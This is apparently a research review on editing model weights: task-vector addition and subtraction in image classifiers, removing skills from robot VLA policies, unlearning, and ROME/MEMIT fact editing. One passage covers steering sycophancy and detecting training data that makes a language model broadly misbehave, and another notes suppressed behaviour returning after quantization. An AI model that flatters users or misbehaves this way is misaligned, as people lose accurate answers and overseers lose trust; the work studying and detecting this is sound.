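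Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, prove that, in the linear approximation, tasks don't interfere if each relies on its own internal features. This rarely holds in practice because tasks share features, and they regard orthogonality as a sign of separate features, not a direct cause of disentanglement. They found that a penalty encouraging orthogonal weight changes raised the accuracy of an eight-task sum in the largest CLIP model from 84.1% to 88.2%. The sum went from 89% to 100% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models, which they describe as a near-total absence of interference. But these figures imply that the separate models' accuracy fell from about 94% to 88%, which explains part of the rise in the ratio. The penalty also limits the length of the task vectors, so orthogonality may not account for all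 of the improvement.

### Where does the separation come from?

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks that started from random weights. The smallest network reached 48.5% accuracy when fine-tuned on one task at a time, but only 5.5% when the sum of the task vectors was added to its starting weights, compared with 5.3% before any training. They concluded that disentanglement arises during pre-training.

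Adding task vectors also failed in the linear approximation of a network starting from scratch, which scored 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% with the sum. Cross terms can't explain this failure, even though they would be larger in a network that has to move its weights much further, because the linear approximation has none. Each task vector must instead have disturbed the answers on every other task. Pre-training seems to reduce this interference, probably because it gives the network features that already respond to different kinds of image.

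Adding task vectors can also work because, when fine-tuning is short, it closely resembles training on all the tasks together, which does not require a network to store its skills separately. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) points out that after one full step of gradient descent, a task vector is the task's gradient multiplied by minus the learning rate. Adding several of these vectors therefore gives exactly the step that joint training would have taken. With more steps, the two results differ by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss.

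### Recovering single tasks from a sum

Adding more task vectors eventually ruins the result. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, asked whether the sum had destroyed the information about each task or only obscured it. Their method, TALL-masks, picks out the weights in the sum that matter for a given task t:

m_t = 1 where |τ_t| ≥ λ_t·|τ_sum − τ_t|, and 0 elsewhere

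The right-hand side contains the combined change from all the other tasks, so the mask keeps a weight if task t's own change is large by comparison. Suppose three tasks change a weight by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.2, for a sum of +0.4. With λ_t = 1, the first task's mask keeps this weight because 0.5 is larger than the others' combined 0.1, while the other two masks drop it. To perform the first task, the network then adds 0.4 to the starting weight, which is close to that task's own change of 0.5.

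The researchers tuned λ_t separately for each task, using validation accuracy. Average accuracies, in percent, were:

| CLIP model and number of tasks | Starting model | Sum of task vectors | Sum with each task's mask | Separate fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | 48.4 | 70.8 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | 56.1 | 60.6 | 90.6 | 91.3 |
| ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | 64.4 | 84.8 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
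| ViT-L/14, 20 tasks | 65.1 | 74.0 | 93.7 | 94.7 |

Without masks, the smaller model kept about half of the gains from fine-tuning on eight tasks and only an eighth of the gains on twenty. With masks, it kept more than 99% of the fine-tuned accuracy in both cases. Stored this way, the twenty models took up 8.2 gigabytes instead of 57.

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues infer that different tasks mostly use non-overlapping sets of weights. The recovery is impressive, but I don't think it shows this, and the best reasons for doubt are in the paper itself. In a controlled experiment, the researchers gave each of eight tasks a separate, random eighth of the weights and let fine-tuning change only those, so the task vectors did not overlap. This was evidently not enough to prevent interference, because adding the vectors did about as much damage as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. The sum kept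 76.6% of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 77.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The same experiment suggests that the choice of which weights to fine-tune matters little for a task. Fine-tuning a random eighth of the network gave an average accuracy of 89.8%, compared with 92.8% when every weight could change. The location of a weight change may therefore reflect which weights training was allowed to change more than where the skill has to be.

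Some weights are "selfish", the researchers' term for weights that only one task's mask selects. Resetting these to their starting values, along with the weights that no mask selected, raised the average accuracy of the twenty-task sum in the larger model from 74.0% to 78.9%. For ordinary sums of task vectors, resetting both groups usually worked better than resetting only the weights that no mask selected. So changes that the masks assigned to one task were still harming others, which should not happen if skills were modular.

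Another problem with the 99% figure is that a mask itself carries information about its task. A later section covers this.

Studies of language models also suggest that conflicts between weights are a poor guide to interference. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that some combinations of tasks fail badly under every merging method they tried. Differences in the models' internal activity predicted which combinations would fail much better than measures of conflict between the weight changes, which barely predicted it. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking internal activity before merging and using weight conflicts as a secondary indicator.

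### Splitting a task vector into parts

If a task vector contains several things, subtracting all of it will remove too much. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, split each vector into a part it shares with others and a part unique to it. In each layer, they find the set of output directions that each task vector can affect, then project from one set onto the next and look for directions that survive nearly unchanged. Those directions form the shared part, and the rest of the vector is its unique part.

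The method made a large difference to negation in Llama-2-7B. The researchers compared a vector for toxic text with those of seven other fine-tuned models, including one trained on physics and one on Roman history, and subtracted only the unique part:

| Edit | Toxicity (ToxiGen, %) | Average score on four non-target tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 35.9 |
| Subtract the whole task vector | 73.1 | 31.5 |
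| Subtract the unique part | 32.1 | 34.2 |

This is better evidence of separability than a successful addition, because the skill was already in the network and the other abilities mostly survived its removal. But which part counts as unique depends on the vectors being compared. With only two vectors, the edit hurt performance on the non-target tests more, presumably because the part treated as unique still contained some general ability.

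The shared parts were more useful than the unique parts for learning a new task. In a test on ten image datasets, Damirchi and colleagues left out one dataset at a time and combined vectors from the others, tuning only their scales on the missing one. Shared parts alone averaged 61.5%, whole vectors 58.3% and unique parts 55.3%, compared with 46.7% for the unedited model. The unique parts also helped with other tasks, so they were not wholly specific to their own tasks. These results suggest that skills have a common core and some material of their own, which neither "modular" nor "distributed" alone describes well.

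In *Task Vector Bases*, Zeng and colleagues test how many separate directions a collection of skills needs by replacing many task vectors with fewer weighted averages. For twelve language tasks, three averages kept up to 97% of the accuracy of all twelve vectors when combined by a merging method with trained masks. With plain addition, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 47.2%. On image tasks, halving the number of vectors slightly raised the accuracy of a twenty-task sum in a small CLIP model, from 60.5% to 61.3%, but cut the accuracy of an eight-task sum in the largest CLIP model from 85.0% to 73.6%.

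Zeng and colleagues also rebuilt approximate versions of the original vectors and subtracted them. In a medium-sized CLIP model, subtracting eight vectors rebuilt from four lowered accuracy on the target tasks to 25.5%, compared with 21.3% for the originals, and ImageNet accuracy was about the same. This does not show that each skill needs only a rough direction, because a rebuilt vector may blend several of the eight tasks, and subtracting it could damage all of them without affecting the ImageNet score.

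Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, remove the common part more simply, by taking the difference between two copies fine-tuned towards and away from a trait:

w = θ(towards) − θ(away) = τ(towards) − τ(away)

Whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the answers, should mostly cancel. Adding w then strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. One test targeted sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On questions unlike those in training, editing the weights changed the substance of the answers more effectively than activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activity instead of its weights.

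Fierro and Roger also used the direction for "evil" behaviour to detect harmful training data. Some narrow data, such as bad advice on one subject, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers compared the weight changes from such training with the "evil" direction. With a few exceptions, they could tell from the similarity which changes came from harmful data, without having to find a prompt that made the model misbehave. So different training runs seem to produce a broad trait by moving the weights in partly similar directions. But the researchers checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, so it is uncertain how selective these edits are.

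Finding a direction in weight space that changes a trait also doesn't show that the trait is stored in the weights being changed. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives conditions under which a small weight change and a shift in activity have the same effect, to first order. The edit may be altering a signal that another part of the network produces, like the signal from earlier neurons that the attention heads passed on in the capital-letters experiment.

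### From single answers to long episodes

Nearly all of these experiments score single answers to images or questions that the researchers chose in advance. Text generation is a partial exception, because each word a model writes becomes part of its next input, but a toxicity score doesn't require every word to be right. Small errors matter more in a robot's closed-loop episodes. Suppose that adding a second task vector changes 1% of the actions on the first task, which would count as excellent disentanglement. If these changes occurred independently and each one made the episode fail, only 13% of 200-step episodes would succeed. Most changed actions would be less serious, but even if only a tenth of them caused failure, about 18% of episodes would fail.

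The definition of disentanglement also assumes that each task has its own fixed set of inputs. This is reasonable for images of cars and handwritten digits, but a robot may open a drawer and turn on a stove in the same kitchen, with nearly identical camera images but different instructions. An edited policy may also soon reach scenes that the data used to measure the error didn't include for either task.

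## Can skills be added to or removed from a robot policy without harming the others?

Subtracting a task vector can remove a skill from a robot policy, but it usually damages other skills too. The best evidence is an August 2026 audit in which Wang and colleagues subtracted ten skills, one at a time, from a VLA model and ran full episodes of every skill after each edit. Adding skills works badly when each one comes from a separately trained policy, but much better when a fine-tuned policy's weights are mixed with its weights from before fine-tuning.

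### Subtracting ten skills, one at a time

The edited policy controls a simulated robot arm and learned all ten tasks in the LIBERO-Goal benchmark together. The tasks share the same scene. Wang and colleagues also trained ten specialists, one for each task, from a common starting point. They subtracted each specialist's task vector, multiplied by a strength α, from the ten-task policy. The specialists' vision encoders stayed frozen during training, so the edit does not change the policy's vision encoder.

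With α = 1, the researchers ran each of the ten edited policies on all ten tasks, with 20 episodes per task, which gave a 10 × 10 matrix of success rates from 2,000 episodes. The unedited policy succeeds at least 95% of the time on every task. The last column below gives each edited policy's average success rate on the other nine tasks as a share of the unedited policy's.

| Skill subtracted | Success on that skill (%) | Other nine skills (% of normal) |
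|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0 | 44 |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 0 | 64 |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 5 | 51 |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 0 | 65 |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 15 | 64 |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 100 | 44 |
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 30 | 10 |
| Turn on the stove | 100 | 37 |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 0 | 0 |
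| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 0 | 0 |

By the audit's thresholds, the first five edits removed their target skill while preserving the others, the next three failed to remove their target, and the last two destroyed the whole policy.

Unlike many failed edits, the three failed removals damaged the policy's other skills, which averaged 30% of normal afterward, compared with 58% after the five successful removals. When the researchers subtracted the vector for turning on the stove, the policy still turned on the stove every time, but its other skills fell to 37% of normal. Subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the stove, with α = 1.1, left that skill at 100% but reduced the three other skills they measured to zero. Changing the weights along the direction in which a specialist learned a skill can evidently harm other skills more than the skill itself. Wang and colleagues suggest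 that the bowl-on-stove vector is misaligned with the way the ten-task policy encodes that task.

Some of the damage may also reflect how fragile a skill is, not what it shares with the target, because a skill that breaks under almost any disturbance will look entangled with all the others. In an earlier test with four of the skills, success on the two-step top-drawer task fell to 0% after every subtraction and to 40% after a norm-matched random edit. Success at putting the bowl on the stove stayed at 90% or higher after all of these edits.

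Chance in training also affects whether a skill can be removed. The researchers trained the middle-drawer specialist three times, changing only the order of the data. Subtracting each resulting vector separately left drawer-opening success at 0%, 70% and 5%. A failed removal may therefore reflect one specialist's training run more than where the ten-task policy stores the skill.

### How strong should the edit be?

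As the edit strength α rose, the target skill failed first, then the others, and at α = 1.5 the policy could not do any of the tasks. For each of the five removable skills, Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest α that reduced the target's success rate to 0%. For the middle drawer this was 0.75, which left three other skills with an average success rate of 75%, compared with 38% at α = 1.

They had chosen these strengths by watching episodes, so they tested them again from 20 new starting positions:

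| Skill removed | α | Success on that skill (%) | Other nine skills (% of normal) | Worst other skill (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 | 78 | 35 |
| Wine bottle on cabinet | 1 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Top drawer and bowl | 1 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Push the plate | 1 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Cream cheese in bowl | 1.25 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The removals held up, with no successes in 100 episodes, but the other skills kept 52% of their normal performance on average, and four of the five edits reduced at least one of them to zero. The useful range of α can be narrow. In the cream cheese edit, with α = 1, the target skill still succeeded 15% of the time and the other skills kept 64% of their performance in the original matrix. Reducing the target's success rate from 15% to zero eliminated nearly all of the other skills' performance.

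Much of this damage comes from the method rather than from how the policy stores its skills. For the middle drawer, Wang and colleagues compared subtraction with gradient difference, which trains the policy to do worse on demonstrations of the target and well on demonstrations of the other tasks. Both methods removed the skill completely, but the other nine skills averaged 88.3% after gradient difference and 73.9% after subtraction, compared with 93.3% before any edit. The same policy could therefore be edited more selectively than subtraction allowed. However, gradient difference requires demonstrations and further training, while subtraction needs neither once the specialists exist.

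Using gradient difference to remove the middle-drawer skill badly damaged only one other skill, the top-drawer task, which fell from 17 successes in 20 to 7. The two drawer skills probably share something in this policy. But a policy can learn the top-drawer task without the middle-drawer skill, since a policy retrained on only the other nine tasks succeeded on the top-drawer task 18 times in 20 and could not open the middle drawer.

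### Where does the edit take effect?

Subtracting only the vision-language part of the middle-drawer vector removed the skill as completely as the full edit did. It also did less harm to three other skills, which averaged 70% instead of 38%. Subtracting only the action head's part left drawer-opening at 80%. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in π0.5, a larger VLA model with about three billion weights. The vision-language edit reduced the target skill to 0%, while the action-head edit left it at 100%.

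In the smaller policy, the size of the edits could explain this result even if the vision-language part does not store the skill. That part accounts for about 97% of the task vector's squared length, so the action head's share of the edit is at most about a sixth as long as the whole (√0.03 ≈ 0.17). An edit that small might fail wherever it was made.

The same problem affects the search for the right depth to edit. Wang and colleagues restricted the edit to an early, middle or late band of the language model's 24 layers. With any single band, success on three target skills stayed between 80% and 100%, while the full edit reduced all three to zero. They point out that each band's edit is smaller than the full one, so this doesn't prove that the skills are distributed across depth.

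The data on edit strength allow a rough check of whether the single-band edits had little effect only because they were smaller. If the three bands have equal shares of the squared length, each band's edit is 1/√3, or 58%, as long as the full edit. A full-depth edit at 60% strength reduced drawer-opening success to 10%, yet each single-band edit left it at 90% or more. For this skill, an edit spread across all depths seems to do more than one of similar total size confined to a single band. The comparison is uninformative for pushing the plate, because full-depth edits at half and three-quarters strength didn't remove that skill either.

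In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) make the stronger claim that unwanted behaviour in VLA models is distributed across vision, language and action. Their method trains a policy to forget some demonstrations, retain others, and keep its behaviour on similar scenes that should not change. It updates the vision encoder first, then the projector that passes visual information to the language model, and finally the upper layers of the language model, which produce the actions. At each stage, it selects layers where the forgetting gradient is large and interferes little with what the policy should keep.

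The evidence comes from applying the method to different parts of OpenVLA, a policy with seven billion weights:

| Parts edited | Task success (%) | Unwanted behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 65 | 12 |
| Projector | 75 | 15 |
| Language model | 74 | 8 |
| Projector and language model | 77 | 6 |
| All three | 78 | 5 |

Editing all three parts worked best, but leaving the vision encoder unedited changed each result by only one point, which is within the usual variation between runs. A behaviour also isn't necessarily stored everywhere an edit can weaken it. To grasp the wrong cup, the policy has to see the cup, connect it to the instruction and produce the movement, and an edit could interrupt any of these steps.

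### Removing two skills at once

If skills occupied separate parts of a policy, then two selective edits should add up to a selective edit for both skills. Wang and colleagues found that they don't. They subtracted the vectors for several skills together and scaled the sum to keep the total edit about the same size:

θ(edited) = θ(ten-task) − (τ₁ + … + τ_k)/√k

Dividing the sum of the vectors by √k works because the vectors are nearly orthogonal. The sum of k orthogonal vectors of equal length is √k times as long as one of them, so the division brings it back to the length of a single vector.

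Removing the middle-drawer and wine-bottle skills together reduced both to 0% success, but the remaining skills also fell to 10%. Combining three or more vectors made the whole policy fail. Each vector was weaker in these combinations than in a single removal, with a strength of 0.71 for a pair. Used alone at roughly that strength, the drawer vector left three other skills at an average of 75%, and the wine-bottle vector left its non-target skills above 80%. If the two vectors had done independent damage, the remaining skills should have kept about 60% of their performance. Interactions between the edits, like the cross term in the earlier expansion, are a plausible cause of the larger drop.

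Removing one skill and then the other at full strength also destroyed the policy. Projecting out the parts of the vectors that might conflict with each other or with the remaining skills didn't help. At full strength, success rates fell to zero on both target skills and on the one non-target skill measured. At half strength, the non-target skill stayed at 100%, but the target skills were only partly removed, with success rates between 15% and 40%.

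### What happens when skills share movements?

Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on other groups of LIBERO tasks and with two other policies. The thresholds for separation are the same as before. The last column averages over every edit, including those that failed to remove their target.

| Policy | Task group | Edits that separated | Average success on non-target skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
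| Original | Goal | 5 of 10 | 37.7 |
| Original | Spatial | 0 of 4 | 61.7 |
| Original | Object | 0 of 4 | 5.8 |
| Original | Long | 0 of 4 | 11.7 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 3 of 3 | 50.8 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 3 of 4 | 54.6 |
| π0.5 | Long | 0 of 4 | 3.3 |

The high figure for the Spatial group is misleading because two of its four edits barely affected any skill. The only edit that fully removed its target skill also reduced the other three to zero.

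In the Object group, every task involves picking up an item and putting it in a basket. An edit that disrupts this movement would break all the tasks, whichever item it was meant to affect. The Long tasks combine several steps, and some steps appear in more than one task. Shared movements are therefore a reasonable explanation for the collapse in both groups, but Wang and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They didn't vary how much the skills overlapped while holding everything else constant.

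Whether a skill can be removed without harming the others also depends on the policy. In the original policy, turning on the stove and putting the bowl on the stove resisted removal, and subtracting the bowl-on-plate skill destroyed all the skills. In π0.5, subtracting each of these three skills reduced its success rate to 0%, while the non-target skills averaged between 57% and 68%.

The angle between task vectors didn't predict how much the other skills were harmed. The mean cosine was between 0.013 and 0.014 in all four task groups, even though average success on the non-target skills ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%. Cosine also didn't predict which skills would be harmed within the Goal group, where its rank correlation with the damage was −0.03 across 56 pairs of skills.

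The researchers also measured how much a small edit shifted the policy's internal activity on the target task relative to other tasks. In the Goal group, skills with higher ratios tended to be easier to remove (rank correlation 0.72). In the Spatial group, however, the one skill that the edit fully removed had the lowest ratio. The researchers did not intend this ratio to predict whether the other skills would survive.

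### Is the skill erased or only masked?

A policy that fails at a task may still contain most of what it needs to perform it. To test this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two policies on drawer-opening: an edited policy from which they had removed the skill, and the base policy, which had never learned it. After 250 training steps, the edited policy opened the drawer 85% of the time and the base policy never did. By 500 steps, their success rates were similar, at 95% and 100%.

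Wang and colleagues take the head start as a sign that subtraction masks a skill without erasing it. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the edited policy. The base policy had not learned the other nine tasks, so it had to learn to control the arm as well as open the drawer. A fairer comparison would use the policy they had retrained on the other nine tasks. If that policy also learned to open the drawer within 250 steps, the head start would come from general competence at the benchmark, not from a hidden copy of the skill. The test also covers only one skill and one training run.

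Two other checks are consistent with masking. On the drawer task, the edited policy's internal activity had an average similarity of 0.89 to the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the researchers had no baseline for unrelated activity. When they reworded the instruction in three ways, the original policy followed the new wordings 80% to 95% of the time and the edited policy never did, so the edit did more than disconnect the skill from one wording.

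Ranjan and Polyzou found that forgotten behaviour can return without retraining. Plain gradient ascent had reduced unwanted behaviour in OpenVLA to 5%, but rounding the policy's weights to 4-bit precision raised it to 16%. With their own method, VLA-Forget, it rose from 5% to 8%. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten demonstrations, so at least some of what produced the behaviour must have survived gradient ascent. Ranjan and Polyzou leave open whether VLA-Forget removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression.

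### Why do specialist robot policies merge badly?

Adding task vectors works even worse than subtracting them. Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors for opening the middle drawer and putting the bowl on the stove, then added the result to the common starting point. The new policy succeeded at neither task, although the drawer specialist opened the drawer 95% of the time. In image classifiers, by contrast, adding two vectors did almost no harm. Adding the full drawer vector to the ten-task policy, which could already open the drawer, cut the policy's success rate on that task to 50%.

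One-step error did not predict such failures. Adding the two vectors at full strength to the vision-language part of the ten-task policy raised its error on recorded demonstrations by 0.05 and left the wine-bottle skill with a 0% success rate. Subtracting the drawer vector raised the error more, by 0.09, but left the wine-bottle skill at 90%.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the policy design that Wang and colleagues later edited. In the same paper, *MergeVLA*, they looked for the cause by merging four OpenVLA specialists, each for a different LIBERO group of ten tasks. Adding the specialists' task vectors together produced a policy that failed every task. Merging only the visual parts and keeping a separate language model for each group gave 44.2% success, compared with 76.5% for the specialists. This suggests that the language model is the main obstacle to merging in OpenVLA.

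They then used the TALL-masks rule to give each task group a mask over the merged weight changes. About 75% of the weights were "selfish", meaning that only one mask selected them. With the masks, the merged OpenVLA reached 62.4%. But the earlier results with image classifiers showed that such masks don't establish that the tasks need different weights.

With masks, the merged version of VLA-Adapter, a smaller policy with a separate action network that starts training from random weights, still scored 0%. Its specialists' action networks were moderately similar in the early blocks but differed sharply in the last ones. When each task group kept its own final action block, success rose to 23.1%.

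Fu and colleagues blamed self-attention, the step in which the action network combines information from its own earlier results. They argue that it carries task-specific differences from block to block and amplifies them. They removed self-attention, so that the action network relies more on the vision-language model, and changed the gate that controls how much information the network takes from that model. They also used masks for the language model and a separate final block for each group. With all of this in place, the merged policy averaged 90.2%, compared with 96.7% for the specialists.

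Plain averaging worked for every block except the last, which is good evidence that specialists can share most of an action network. But the system uses the first observation of each episode to choose a mask and a final block, then runs that version of the network for the rest of the episode. This makes it closer to four related policies that share most of their weights than to one set of weights with forty skills.

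How much of the network must stay separate also varies. Fu and colleagues merged specialists for three different two-armed robots, each trained on a different task. The specialist for passing a block from one arm to the other succeeded 46% of the time. With the best merging method, the merged policy succeeded at this task 0% of the time when the last two action blocks were kept separate, and 38% when the last three were.

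These failures probably occur partly because the action network starts from random weights. Wang and colleagues' specialists all began with the same random values in their action heads, but their vectors still didn't combine, as with the image classifiers trained from scratch. Starting from the same weights seems to help much more when those weights already encode useful features.

### Mixing a fine-tuned policy with its starting point

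Weight merging is more successful when it adds one skill to a policy that already has many. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, fine-tuned a general-purpose VLA model on a new task, then averaged its weights with those from before fine-tuning:

θ(merged) = (1 − α)θ(before) + αθ(after)

This is the same as θ(before) + ατ, which adds a scaled task vector to the general policy. Unlike merging specialists, it uses only one vector and starts from a policy that can already control the robot.

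In simulation, the longer ordinary fine-tuning ran, the worse the policy became at its earlier tasks. The policy also struggled with new versions of the task it had just learned. On a real robot, the researchers taught the policy to wipe a whiteboard and put plates in a drying rack, using 50 to 100 demonstrations of each task. The standard methods succeeded 70% to 80% of the time in familiar conditions, but only 30% to 50% of the time with new objects, backgrounds or camera positions.

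In those new conditions, the merged policies succeeded on the whiteboard task almost 80% of the time and on the plates task more than 60% of the time. On 44 other real-world tasks, they did about as well as the original policy. Merging helped more when the original policy had learned from more data, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from abilities that policy already had.

Success on the new task did not rise in proportion to α. It was near zero when the merged weights were too close to the original ones, and it peaked somewhat short of full fine-tuning, probably because the last part of the weight change mostly fits details of the demonstrations and isn't needed for the skill.

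Yadav and colleagues also varied α separately for the vision encoder, the language model and the action network. The language model's setting mattered most. In one simulated task, the best policies used the fully fine-tuned weights for vision and action, but only 80% of the fine-tuning change to the language model. Across three tasks, merging the language model alone worked about as well as merging everything. This fits the audit's finding that subtraction acts mainly through the vision-language part. But the experiment measured success on new versions of the learned task, so it doesn't show which part matters most for preserving the old skills.

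The researchers then taught the robot both tasks in sequence, merging after each one. The final policy was better at both tasks than a policy that was retrained on some of its original data during fine-tuning but not merged. Two skills are too few to show how many could be added this way, and the audit gives reason for caution, because performance collapsed rapidly when two or three vectors were subtracted.

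### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Physical RSI*, use the same kind of averaging after reinforcement learning from recorded episodes. They create several mixtures of the old and new weights, run each on all 42 tasks in the simulated benchmark RoboDojo-Sim, and keep the best. Their policy came first with a success rate of 20.7%, compared with 14.9% for the next best. They didn't test the system without averaging, so it isn't clear how much it contributes.

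Average success can hide damage to particular skills. Jayasinghe, Gontero and Trivedi (2026), in *When Robots Sleep*, therefore also score pairs of related skills by the weaker member of each pair:

pairwise reliability = average of min(Sᵢ, Sⱼ)

Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the success rates of the two skills. A policy that opens doors 90% of the time and drawers 10% of the time has an average success rate of 50% but a pairwise reliability of 10%.

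Researchers trained one shared policy by reinforcement learning on five simulated tasks in sequence, including opening a door, opening a drawer and pressing a button. After each task, they saved a frozen critic, a network that estimates how good an action is, along with a sample of the states the robot had visited. They then adjusted the policy offline with gradients from all the saved critics, weighted so that no single skill dominated.

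This method raised average success by 64% and doubled pairwise reliability compared with the best competing method. The final policy had no separate modules or masks for different tasks. Jayasinghe and colleagues found weights that supported more of the skills at once, so at least some of the forgetting under the other methods came from how those methods updated the policy rather than from limited network capacity.

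## Does finding where something is stored tell you where to edit it?

Finding where a network stores a skill or fact usually does not tell you where to edit it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with facts in language models, where the standard method for locating a fact barely predicts which layer is best to edit. They have done less testing on broader abilities such as mathematics, and the results so far give little reason to expect locating to work better there.

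### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

- Clean run: the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record its internal activity.
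- Corrupted run: they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
- Restored run: they keep the noise but put back the clean activity at one word and one layer.

If "Seattle" becomes more likely again in the third run, the restored activity carried information about the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15's activity at the end of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each word separately, and little from attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store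 any fact equally well.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

To test this account, the researchers tried to rewrite facts in a single MLP. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's output weight matrix W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the input to the matrix when the model reads a subject's name, and the value v = Wk is the matrix's output.

Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME reads the name after 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys to get k\*. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it edits the table:

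W(new) = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W(new) by k\* gives exactly v\*. The researchers use Wikipedia text to estimate the matrix C, which summarises the keys the model already uses. C matters because similar subjects have similar keys. In a toy example, suppose the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and another Seattle landmark's key is (0.6, 0.8). The first number in each value is support for Seattle and the second is support for Paris. If the rows of W are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), both landmarks have the value (1, 0) before the edit, which places them in Seattle.

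| Landmark | Before the edit | Edit that ignores C | Edit that uses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Other landmark | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1, 0) |

Both edits move the Space Needle to Paris, but the one that ignores C also moves the other landmark most of the way there. The last column shows the case where nearly all existing keys resemble the other landmark's key. C⁻¹k\* then points almost exactly along (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to that key, so the edit leaves the other landmark where it was.

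Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When they fine-tuned one layer instead, this figure fell to 40.4%.

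ROME is therefore quite selective, but although its edit is confined to one layer, it can change all of the roughly 10 million weights in the matrix it edits. The edit also works in only one direction. For example, changing the model's output for prompts about the Space Needle doesn't change its output for prompts that ask for a landmark in Seattle.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, changes each table by

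Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains all the new keys, R is the difference between the values we want and the values the table now returns, and C₀ summarises the old keys. ROME forces one new value to be exactly right, while MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The change to layer 3 removes a sixth of the difference, the change to layer 4 removes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 removes the rest.

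After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time, and 88.6% of the time with rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, it preferred the true answer 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row instead brought all three figures to about 50%.

### Do edits work best where tracing points?

ROME's edits generalised best in the middle layers, where the average causal tracing effect was also large. This looked like good evidence for causal tracing, but averages can hide differences between facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that many seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If tracing finds the right place to edit, ROME should work worse on those facts.

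It didn't. For each fact, the researchers compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, measured as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

rewrite score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

The correlation between tracing results and rewrite scores was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

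These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because there was little variation in ROME's scores to explain. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the effect of layer choice probably comes from failures at that one layer. But Hase and colleagues found much the same result with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and when they scored ROME's edits on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects.

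They also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most with a task they designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success than layer choice did.

An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh what the others add. If several layers together add 3 units of support for Seattle, and an edit elsewhere adds 5 units for Paris, the model will answer Paris even though the original information is still there. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

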